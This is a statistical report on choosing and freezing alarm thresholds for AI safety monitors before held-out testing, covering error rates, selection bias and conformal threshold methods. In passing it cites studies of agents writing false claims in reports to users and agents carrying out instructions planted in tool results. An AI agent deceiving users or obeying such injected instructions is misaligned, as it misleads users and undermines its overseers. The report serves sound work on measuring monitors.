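# Setting and freezing thresholds for AI monitors before held-out testing

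## Monitor scores, alarm thresholds and release criteria

An AI monitor is a program that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs for a specified kind of harm. It scores each conversation, output or action and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, the alarm threshold. An alarm may block a reply, trigger a slower and more expensive monitor, or send the case to a human reviewer. Before a developer relies on a monitor, someone has to test it on cases with known answers to measure how many harmful cases it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. The test is informative only if the developer has fixed the monitor, its alarm threshold and the standard for passing before anyone sees the results. Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose the cut-off for a diagnostic test.

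Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Others are text classifiers, which read the words, or language models prompted to judge the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like other monitors that produce scores, these probes raise an alarm on a conversation x if its score s(x) is above the alarm threshold τ. The prompted language models in the paper's comparison returned only yes or no. Such a monitor has no score to compare with a threshold, so the developer has to freeze the wording of the prompt instead.

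Training a monitor produces a score but doesn't determine the threshold for raising an alarm. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold a decision parameter rather than a model parameter, because it depends on how someone weighs one kind of error against the other. A threshold of 0.9 may flag one harmless conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on the monitor and the traffic. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, therefore treats a threshold as meaningful only together with the false alarm rate it produces.

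"Threshold" can also mean the performance a monitor must reach before release, such as a miss rate below 5%. This report calls this a release criterion. An alarm threshold is a value on the score scale and applies to one case at a time, while a release criterion is usually an error rate and applies to the monitor as a whole. Moving the alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 changes which conversations the monitor flags. Tightening the release criterion from 5% to 2% does not change the flags, but it may prevent the monitor from being released. Developers have to set both before the test, because otherwise they could lower the alarm threshold until the miss rate meets the criterion, or relax the criterion enough to pass almost any monitor.

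Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, separates alarm thresholds from release criteria in an audit of activation probes. Gao chose each threshold to keep false alarms within a budget of 5% or 10%, and separately required the monitor to detect at least 80% of the target cases. On a benchmark of high-stakes user inputs, a monitor that combined activations with text features detected 64% at the 5% budget and 74% at the 10% budget. On a second benchmark, where the task was to predict a model's refusals, the figures were 72% and 78%. All four thresholds stayed within their false alarm budgets on the test data, but neither monitor met the 80% criterion. Part of the shortfall on the first benchmark may come from a cautious threshold, since the one meant for 5% flagged under 1% of the harmless inputs. A looser threshold might have detected more cases, but Gao would have had to choose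 it using the test data. Gao set the 80% criterion for this audit and does not claim that it applies generally.

### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. An average day then looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 9 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 1,009 |
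| No alarm | 1 (false negative) | 998,990 (true negatives) | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The standard error rates are calculated down the columns. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag, here 1 in 10. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, or 90%; machine-learning papers also call it recall, detection rate or true positive rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 1,000 out of 999,990. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate, or 99.9%.

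Precision comes from reading along the top row. It is the share of alarms that are real, and here it is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. The reason it is so low is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, which in this example is 1 in 100,000. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

If the developer tests the same monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, it raises about 900 true alarms and one false alarm, so its precision is 99.9%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over from a balanced test to real traffic as long as the harmful and harmless cases are of the same kind in both. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the developer has to recalculate it for deployment.

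When harm is this rare, detecting more of it barely improves precision. Halving the miss rate adds half a true alarm a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms a day and raises precision to 8%. The rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half of all alarms to be real. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that helps doctors find early cancers of the oesophagus, also warns that a low false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when the disease is uncommon. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set the alarm threshold for their Gemini probes, weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

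Whether a precision of 0.9% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. At five minutes each, 1,009 human reviews a day take 84 hours of work. Passing a case to a second monitor takes far less work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version of Anthropic's defence, in which a cheap first monitor sends about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. The researchers set the stronger monitor's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, or 500 flags per million instead of 3,800. These rates cover all traffic, including harmful cases, but at a base rate close to the example's they are almost the same as false alarm rates.

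Alarm counts from a running service can't be used to calculate a monitor's miss rate, because nobody knows which of the cases that raised no alarm were harmful. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI used a monitor to check tens of millions of its own coding agents' work sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported. This is some evidence about misses, but only the kind an employee would notice. Estimating the miss rate properly requires a set of cases already labelled harmful, which developers usually have to build when the harm is rare.

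An error rate also needs a unit, such as a step or a task. Gao points out that a monitor that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm on one harmless task. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 10-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 20-step task has a 64% chance. Real steps are rarely independent, so the true figure for 10 steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The unit for a false alarm budget should be whatever a reviewer has to deal with or a user sees interrupted.

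### The ROC curve and its limits

Each alarm threshold gives a false alarm rate and a sensitivity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

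AUROC measures how well the score ranks cases, averaged over all thresholds, most of which no developer would deploy. The monitor in the example above runs at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The part of the curve from zero to 0.1% covers a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it can change the area by at most 0.001. A monitor that catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, and everything from that point on, has an AUROC of 0.99, but at 0.1% it would miss all 10 harmful conversations.

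Real monitors come close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents write for their users, and measured an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 19% of the sessions that contained such claims at a false alarm rate of 1%, 57% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These percentages are coarse because there were only 37 such sessions. The false alarm rates are also per turn rather than per session. Sessions in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so a 1% rate per turn could mean a false alarm in as many as 16% of harmless sessions. Gao reports a more extreme case from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent meets hostile instructions planted in the results of its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out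 the planted instruction.

AUROC can rank one monitor above another that catches more harmful requests at the chosen threshold. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and then ran them on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests. The classifier WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 and flagged 54% of the harmful requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard had an AUROC of 0.86 and flagged 59%.

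The measure is still useful early in development for checking whether a score carries any signal. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of monitors for image classifiers, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note that a high value suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that anyone can easily find it. Monitors are more fairly compared by their sensitivity at the same false alarm rate, since any monitor catches more if it flags more. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used this method to compare probes with the refusals of the models being probed. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At this matched false alarm rate, probes reading the model just before its reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, and the refusals caught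 32%.

### From training to the release decision

Developers first train the monitor, then set its alarm threshold on a calibration set, freeze everything, test once on held-out data, and finally decide on release. This order works only if they do not reuse data from one step in a later one.

| Data | May influence | May not influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The monitor's parameters or prompt | The alarm threshold; the error rates reported for release |
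| Selection set | Which version of the monitor goes forward | The error rates reported for release |
| Calibration set | The alarm threshold | The monitor's parameters; the error rates reported for release |
| Held-out data | The release decision | The monitor, the alarm threshold, the release criterion |

The first three together are the development data. The calibration set has to stay out of training because a monitor has already been fitted to its training cases and tends to give the harmless ones lower scores than it will give new harmless cases. A threshold set on those cases would be too low and would raise more false alarms in use than the developer planned. *IdeaLens* also separates calibration from selection. It sets its threshold on 80,000 human-written documents, none of them from the set used to choose among saved versions of the detector. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe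 from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on their validation data, and set the threshold on the same data. Both choices are part of development, so sharing the data doesn't compromise the later test, but the chosen probe's error on those data is probably lower than its error on new data would be.

Held-out data must not influence any of these choices, and keeping it in a separate file does not guarantee that. In the published split of the refusal benchmark, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, 52 of them among the cases reserved for calibration. Detection at the 5% budget fell only from 72% to 71% when measured on the 762 clean requests, but nobody could have known the effect was this small without checking. Gao's own procedure divides the data by the underlying request or task before any training, so that two versions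 of one request cannot end up in different sets.

The confirmatory test has to measure both error rates again, because a threshold's false alarm rate can differ from its rate on the calibration set. Gao had set a threshold for at most 10% false alarms, but it produced 18.7% on AgentDojo. The developer then compares the results with the release criterion, and the outcome may be inconclusive. Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases for the AgentDojo test to count but got 38. Gao reported the test as having insufficient support and did not run more cases to reach 40.

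## The error from choosing a threshold on the test data

If a developer skips the calibration set, picks the best alarm threshold by trying them all on the test data, and reports its error rates on those same data, the reported rates will usually be better than the rates the monitor achieves in use. This happens even if the developer counts every error correctly. Error rates measured on a sample depend partly on chance, and the threshold that looks best is likely to be one that chance made look better than it is.

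### How selection favours lucky results

Suppose a monitor has three candidate thresholds with the same true Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A monitor that flags at random has an index of 0, and a perfect one has an index of 1. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity by the same amount. The developer tests all three thresholds on 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases and ranks them by their measured index.

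| Alarm threshold | True sensitivity | True specificity | True index | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases not flagged | Measured index |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 86% | 78% | 0.64 | 42 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 84% | 0.64 | 41 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 90% | 0.64 | 36 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.60 |

Every count is one case away from its expected value. The developer picks 0.7 and reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 86%, both two points too high. If the chance errors had gone the other way at each threshold, the measured index would have been 0.68 at thresholds 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.60 at threshold 0.7. The developer would then have picked 0.6 or 0.8 and overstated the index by the same amount.

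The general argument is short. Write J(τ) for the true index at threshold τ and Ĵ(τ) for the measured one. For a threshold fixed in advance, luck cancels out over many samples, so Ĵ(τ) averages J(τ). Now let τ* be the threshold that is truly best and τ̂ the one that measures best in a given sample. In every sample Ĵ(τ̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(τ*), because τ̂ has the highest measured value of all. Averaging over samples gives

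E[Ĵ(τ̂)] ≥ J(τ*) ≥ E[J(τ̂)].

On average, then, the reported index is at least as high as the highest true index the monitor could achieve at any threshold. The true index at the chosen threshold is never above that maximum and is usually somewhat below it. Statisticians call the gap between reported and true performance optimism.

Setting a threshold on the test data to meet a false alarm budget also makes the measured false alarm rate optimistic. Suppose the developer has 100 harmless test cases and lowers the threshold as far as possible while only one of them raises an alarm. The measured rate is 1% only because the developer chose the threshold to produce that rate. The threshold sits at the second-highest of the 100 scores, and a new harmless case of the same kind has a 2 in 101 chance of exceeding it, so the expected rate is about 2%. With 1,000 harmless cases and ten alarms, the expected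 rate is 1.1%. If Gao had set the 10% threshold on the AgentDojo test cases, the measured rate would have been within budget instead of 18.7%.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, measured the effect for medical tests by simulating studies of different sizes. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, choosing the cut-off from a study's own data gave estimates of about 90% for each in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference to the bias at a given sample size.

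### The PHQ-9 study

Simulated scores may be tidier than real ones, so Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) used real patients' answers in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The PHQ-9 has nine items and a total score from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more is the standard sign that someone should be assessed for major depression. The researchers pooled 100 primary studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated this pool as the whole population. Its best cut-off by the Youden index was 8 or higher, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

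They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, treating each sample as a new study. In each one, they found the cut-off with the highest Youden index, then recorded sensitivity and specificity in that same sample at both that cut-off and a fixed cut-off of 8. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the population's sensitivity and specificity at 8.

| Participants per sample | Depressed participants (average) | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | Sensitivity, fixed cut-off | Specificity, fixed cut-off |
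|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

In samples of 100, the reported miss rate averaged 13.2%, while the true miss rate at the population's best cut-off was 19.6%. Since no cut-off has a higher true index than the best one, the reported index exceeded the true index of the cut-off chosen in each sample by at least 7 points on average.

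The chosen cut-offs also varied widely. In samples of 100 they ranged from 2 to 21, and the choice was 8 in only 17% of samples. In samples of 1,000 the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, but the choice was still 8 in only a third. Several cut-offs near the best one perform almost equally well, so a little noise can change which one is chosen. Thresholds for text classifiers can vary in the same way. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a study on detecting stigmatising posts about stuttering, trained a classifier from 20 random seeds and set a threshold for each on validation data. The thresholds were 0.36 ± 0.23, but their average overall score on the test data was essentially the same as with a default threshold of 0.5. The choice mainly affected the balance between missed posts and false alarms.

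Nearly all the bias in the PHQ-9 samples was in sensitivity, because few participants were depressed. In a sample of 100, one more detected case raises sensitivity by about 10 points, while one fewer false alarm raises specificity by about 1 point. Most of the chance variation in the Youden index therefore comes from sensitivity, and choosing the cut-off with the highest index tends to select one whose measured sensitivity is too high by chance. Levis and colleagues also point to the distribution of scores. Participants without depression mostly had very low scores, with a median of 3, while the scores of depressed participants spread widely around 13. Changing the cut-off could therefore raise measured sensitivity considerably while lowering specificity only a little.

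A simulation with the proportions reversed supports the scarcity explanation. Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis*, simulated studies of 50 people in which 60% had the disease, so healthy people were the smaller group. In a setting where scores varied equally in both groups, choosing the cut-off on the full sample overstated specificity by 5.8 points and sensitivity by 2.8. For an AI monitor, the scarce cases are usually the harmful ones, so a threshold picked on the test data will tend to understate the miss rate more than the false-alarm rate.

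The specificity from a single PHQ-9 sample can be unreliable even though the average bias is small. Reported specificity was 16 to 17 points below the population's figure in samples where the chosen cut-off was 5 or lower, and 9 to 11 points above it where the cut-off was 11 or higher. These differences nearly cancel in the average, though they are partly real, since a lower cut-off does flag more healthy people.

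When the cut-off was fixed at 8, the average figures were within 1 point of the population's at every sample size. A real research team would not know that 8 was best, but fixing any cut-off beforehand, even a poor one, removes the bias, because its measured accuracy will on average equal its true accuracy. Fixing the cut-off does not reduce ordinary sampling noise. With ten depressed participants, the standard error of the sensitivity is still about 12 points.

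The study used only the Youden index, which Levis and colleagues describe as prone to overestimation, so other selection rules may give somewhat different numbers. An earlier study of the same design, which they summarise, found the same pattern with a different questionnaire, a screening test for depression around childbirth. It drew samples from 13,255 people who had completed the test and found sensitivity overstated by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

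Published studies often use samples small enough for the bias to be large. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three quarters of these studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new cut-off in their population. The resampling produced such differences within a single population, so they don't by themselves show that different groups of patients need different cut-offs. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reports that diagnostic studies still frequently choose and evaluate thresholds on the same data, and that reviewers often rate the resulting risk of bias as low.

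### Other choices made on test results

The argument applies to anything a developer selects by its test results, including the wording of a prompt or the random seed for training. Suppose a developer tests ten monitor prompts, each with a true miss rate of 20%, on 100 harmful cases and requires a miss rate below 15% for release. A single prompt chosen beforehand has an 8% chance of passing by luck. If the ten results were independent, the best prompt would have a 57% chance of passing. Because the prompts are tested on the same cases and tend to miss the same hard ones, the best prompt's chance of passing would normally be between 8% and 57%.

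*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this effect for systems that improve their own prompts. In each round, a language model writes several new versions of a prompt, and the system keeps the one that scores highest on a small selection set. The researchers compared the winner's lead on the selection set with its lead on 600 held-out questions, in nine settings and with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. The winner kept about as much of its lead as a simple model of random noise predicted.

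Selection on test data can also distort comparisons between systems. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits software that detects intrusions from records of a computer's activity. The audit applied three rules for choosing which saved version of a training run to keep to the same ten runs of each model design. One of the rules used the labels of the test attacks. The apparent gap between the designs changed with the rule.

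Monitors for AI agents involve more choices of this kind. A monitor that scores every step needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the highest or the average. Three such rules, five prompts and 20 thresholds make 300 combinations. Many of them flag nearly the same cases, so the best result is overstated less than it would be with 300 independent attempts, but each extra option can raise the best measured result and never lower it. A developer who tests, adjusts and tests again on one held-out set accumulates the same error.

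Excluding cases after seeing the results is harder to spot, because it can look like quality control. Say a monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful cases. The developer rereads the 10 misses, decides two were not clearly harmful and drops them, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8.2% (8 of 98). If unclear cases are equally common among the 90 that the monitor caught, the same review would have dropped 18 of them, and the miss rate would have stayed at 10%. Developers should therefore set the rules for excluding cases before the test, and reviewers should apply them without knowing which cases the monitor missed.

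### Corrections and their limits

More data reduces the optimism if it includes more of the scarce cases. *CARE-X* (2026), which studies a model that reads chest X-rays, chose thresholds on the same 1,047 images it used for evaluation. To estimate the resulting bias, it then chose thresholds on two thirds of the images and measured performance on the remaining third, rotating so that each third was held out once. For four findings, sensitivity and specificity changed by at most 3.8 points. The check left out a fifth finding, misplaced tubes and lines, because only 38 images showed it, too few to estimate a stable threshold. The bias for that finding could have been especially large.

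That rotation is called cross-validation. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on four, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Cilluffo and colleagues found that this removed nearly all the bias. In the setting described above, the true misclassification rate was 17.1%. Choosing and testing the threshold on the full sample gave an estimate of 13.1%, while fivefold cross-validation gave 17.1%. Splitting each sample once, with two thirds for choosing and one third for testing, was about as accurate on average but less precise, because only 17 people remained for the test. The standard deviation of the estimated sensitivity was 15 percentage points with the single split and 8 with cross-validation.

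Bootstrap correction estimates the optimism and subtracts it. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeats the whole threshold selection on it. The chosen threshold will usually perform better on the new sample than on the original data, and the difference is one estimate of the optimism. The developer averages this difference over several hundred draws and subtracts the average from the original measured performance. Levis and colleagues suggested such methods for depression screening but did not test them. Leeflang and colleagues tried other remedies, such as smoothing the ROC curve or assuming a particular distribution of scores. These reduced the bias but worked less well when their assumptions were wrong.

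Cross-validation and the bootstrap correct only for choices that a program can repeat. If a developer read the missed cases and rewrote the prompt in response, rerunning the threshold selection does not remove the effect of that rewrite from the estimate. Cross-validation also produces a different threshold in each round. Cilluffo and colleagues note that one may then use the full dataset to set the final threshold. In that case, the estimate describes the selection procedure, and nobody has tested the final threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it.

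Resampling also can't show how a threshold performs on data from elsewhere. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) compared two ways of choosing thresholds for detecting pneumonia in children's X-rays. One used validation data, and the other used the test labels, only to measure the gap. Choosing on the test labels raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 8.3 points. Some of this gain may be due to luck and some to a real difference between the validation and test images. Cross-validation within the test set would remove the luck but still tune the threshold to the test images.

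Choosing the threshold on other data and then leaving it fixed avoids these problems. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) did this for every detector. This approach can reveal failures as well as correct the numbers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests language models that check mathematical proofs, and its main results use thresholds picked on the evaluation set. A further test instead set the thresholds using 100 valid solutions to other problems, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The paper's own method then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and caught 45 of 58 flawed ones. A simpler method, which counted votes against a solution from 16 separate judgments, caught none of the flawed ones, because meeting the 5% target would have required more than 16 votes to reject a solution.

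## Choosing the alarm threshold on development data

Developers can use a calibration set to count how many harmful and harmless cases a monitor would flag at each threshold, but they still have to decide which balance of errors to accept. They can minimise the expected loss from errors, cap the false alarm rate, cap the miss rate, match the number of alarms to the available reviewers, or maximise the Youden index. These aims can give very different thresholds for the same monitor. If developers cap the false alarm rate, a threshold that keeps it at 1% on 1,000 calibration cases will more often than not produce a rate above 1% on new ones.

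### What the threshold should achieve

The cost rule applies most directly when the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 20% of the cases scored 0.2 really are harmful. (This sense of "calibrated" is separate from the calibration set.) Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a case is harmful with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

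p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the monitor should flag every case with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. This rule assumes that someone can measure both kinds of error on the same scale, and that the thousandth false alarm of the day is no worse than the first. It also assumes the probabilities are correct at the base rate of real traffic, which they usually aren't if the monitor was trained on a balanced dataset. If half the training cases were harmful but only 1 in 100,000 real conversations is, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.1%. The score would have to exceed 0.999 for the true probability to reach 1%. Clinical researchers weight errors the same way in a measure called net benefit.

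A developer can avoid stating costs by setting a cap, α, on the false alarm rate and choosing the threshold that detects as many harmful cases as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it where people can't agree on costs or would find it morally unacceptable to weigh them, as in some medical diagnoses. Gao also chose a cap, because the audit had not measured the cost of a false review or a wrongly blocked task. A developer more worried about misses can cap the miss rate instead and accept whatever false alarms result.

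A team that can review 200 alarms a day can set the threshold at the score that 200 conversations exceed on an average day. This requires only recent, unlabeled traffic, but it assumes that the volume and mix of traffic stay steady, and it puts no limit on misses. Some teams might instead review the 200 highest-scoring conversations each day. That keeps the workload constant, but the threshold then changes with the traffic, so there is no single threshold to freeze and test.

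The Youden index gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, whatever the base rate. Part of its appeal may be that it doesn't require estimating how bad each kind of error is or setting a cap on false alarms, but at a low base rate it produces a very large number of false alarms.

To compare the five aims, take the earlier service with a million conversations a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose the monitor's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless conversations and 4 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This would be a very good monitor, with an AUROC of 0.998.

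| Aim | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarms per day | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that would justify the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest Youden index | 2.00 | 2.3% | 22,750 | 100,000 |
| Miss rate of at most 5% | 2.36 | 5% | 9,260 | 24,000 |
| False alarm rate of at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 18% | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 200 alarms per day | 3.55 | 33% | 193 | 200 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 3.73 | 39% | 97 | 100 |

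The last column comes from the expected cost per conversation, b·m·C_FN + (1 − b)·f·C_FP, where b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Each threshold minimises this sum for one ratio of the two costs. Maximising the Youden index means minimising m + f, which minimises expected cost when b·C_FN = (1 − b)·C_FP. For that to hold at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a miss would have to be as bad as 99,999 false alarms. In the pooled PHQ-9 data, where about 10% of participants had major depression, a miss would have to be as bad as about 9 false alarms, which is far easier to defend. Google DeepMind weighted the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate for its Gemini probes, which would imply that a miss is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms at the base rate in this example.

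So a team that sets a cap to avoid deciding how much weight to give a missed case has still chosen a weight implicitly, and it can use this calculation to check whether that weight is reasonable. If harmful conversations became ten times rarer, the cost rule would call for a higher threshold, while a capped threshold would stay the same and the weight it implies would rise tenfold.

A cap on the overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only visible text and task information raised false alarms on 2 of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%, at the 5% budget. Both were among the roughly 14 cases set in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14%. A developer could instead cap the rate in every group, but each group would need enough calibration cases, and several groups in AgentDojo had too few.

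Some developers want to cap both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), on monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task, includes a procedure for this. For each candidate threshold, the procedure computes a p-value for each cap and uses the larger one to determine whether the threshold is acceptable. It then selects the acceptable threshold that catches the most failures early enough, or no threshold if none is acceptable. In the normal-distribution example, no threshold could satisfy both a 5% cap on misses and a 0.1% cap on false alarms, so the developer would need a better monitor or looser caps.

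The false alarm budget can also guide training. In an exploratory analysis of the refusal benchmark, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only at false alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before this analysis. A similar attempt at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

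### The plain empirical rule

Suppose the developer has chosen a 1% cap on false alarms and has scores for 1,000 harmless calibration cases. Let n be the number of harmless cases and k(τ) the number that score above the threshold τ. The obvious rule is to take the lowest τ for which

k(τ) / n ≤ α.

With 1,000 cases and a 1% cap, the monitor can flag at most 10 of them. The threshold is therefore the 11th-highest score, and the monitor flags only cases that score strictly higher.

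To find out how often this rule breaks the cap, let c be the score that exactly 1% of all harmless cases exceed, including the cases nobody has collected. Any threshold below c breaks the cap. The 11th-highest calibration score lies below c exactly when at most 10 calibration scores exceed c. Each calibration score has a 1% chance of exceeding c, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of 10 or fewer is 58%. In general, a threshold that leaves k calibration scores above it breaks the cap with probability

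P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) = Σ (n choose j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k.

The formula is exact when no two scores are equal. It doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor. With 10,000 harmless cases and 100 scores above the threshold, the plain rule still breaks the cap 53% of the time, though usually by a smaller margin.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 cases of each class, and set a threshold on each to cap the error rate at 5%. Only about half the thresholds kept the true error rate within the cap. Cross-validation didn't help, because averaging the error over five parts of the data still only estimates the rate and adds no safety margin.

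### Conformal risk control

A small correction makes the cap hold on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed a method that, for a false alarm cap, selects the lowest τ for which

[k(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen harmless case as a false alarm. With 1,000 cases and a 1% cap, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the method leaves 9 scores above the threshold.

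The proof for this case uses only ranks. If the new harmless case and the 1,000 calibration cases are all of the same kind, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The threshold is the 10th-highest calibration score, so the new case raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or 0.999%. Under the plain rule, the probability is the 1.1% calculated earlier, just over the cap.

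The general method works for any loss with an upper limit B, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. The condition is then

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The requirement holds for false alarms, because each one counts as a loss of 1 and raising the threshold can only remove them. It also holds for misses, with the direction reversed, because lowering the threshold can only remove misses. It fails for a weighted sum of the two errors, because raising the threshold lowers the loss on harmless cases and raises it on harmful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this requirement the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever cap the user has chosen.

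They tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, capping the share of polyp pixels it missed at 10%. Across 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the average miss rate was 9.87%. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many of them. Some of this variation comes from differences in the test images and some from differences in the thresholds.

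The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes. For the threshold that leaves 9 scores above it, the binomial formula gives a 46% chance that the true false alarm rate is over 1%. An average guarantee may suit a company that recalibrates hundreds of monitors and cares about their combined false alarms. It is less useful to a developer who freezes one threshold and applies it to millions of conversations, because a threshold that is too low by chance will produce too many false alarms for as long as it is in use.

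### High-probability control

The binomial formula can also set the threshold. The developer chooses a small probability δ, such as 5%, and takes the lowest τ for which

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k(τ)) ≤ δ.

The true false alarm rate is then within the cap with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Tong, Feng and Li call this method the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. They sort the calibration cases by score and use the formula to choose which score becomes the threshold. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% cap, leaving 5 scores above the threshold gives a 6.6% risk of exceeding the cap. Leaving 4 gives a 2.9% risk, so 4 is the most that 95% assurance allows.

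| Method | Condition | Calibration scores above the threshold | Average true false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain rule | k/1,000 ≤ 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 1% | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
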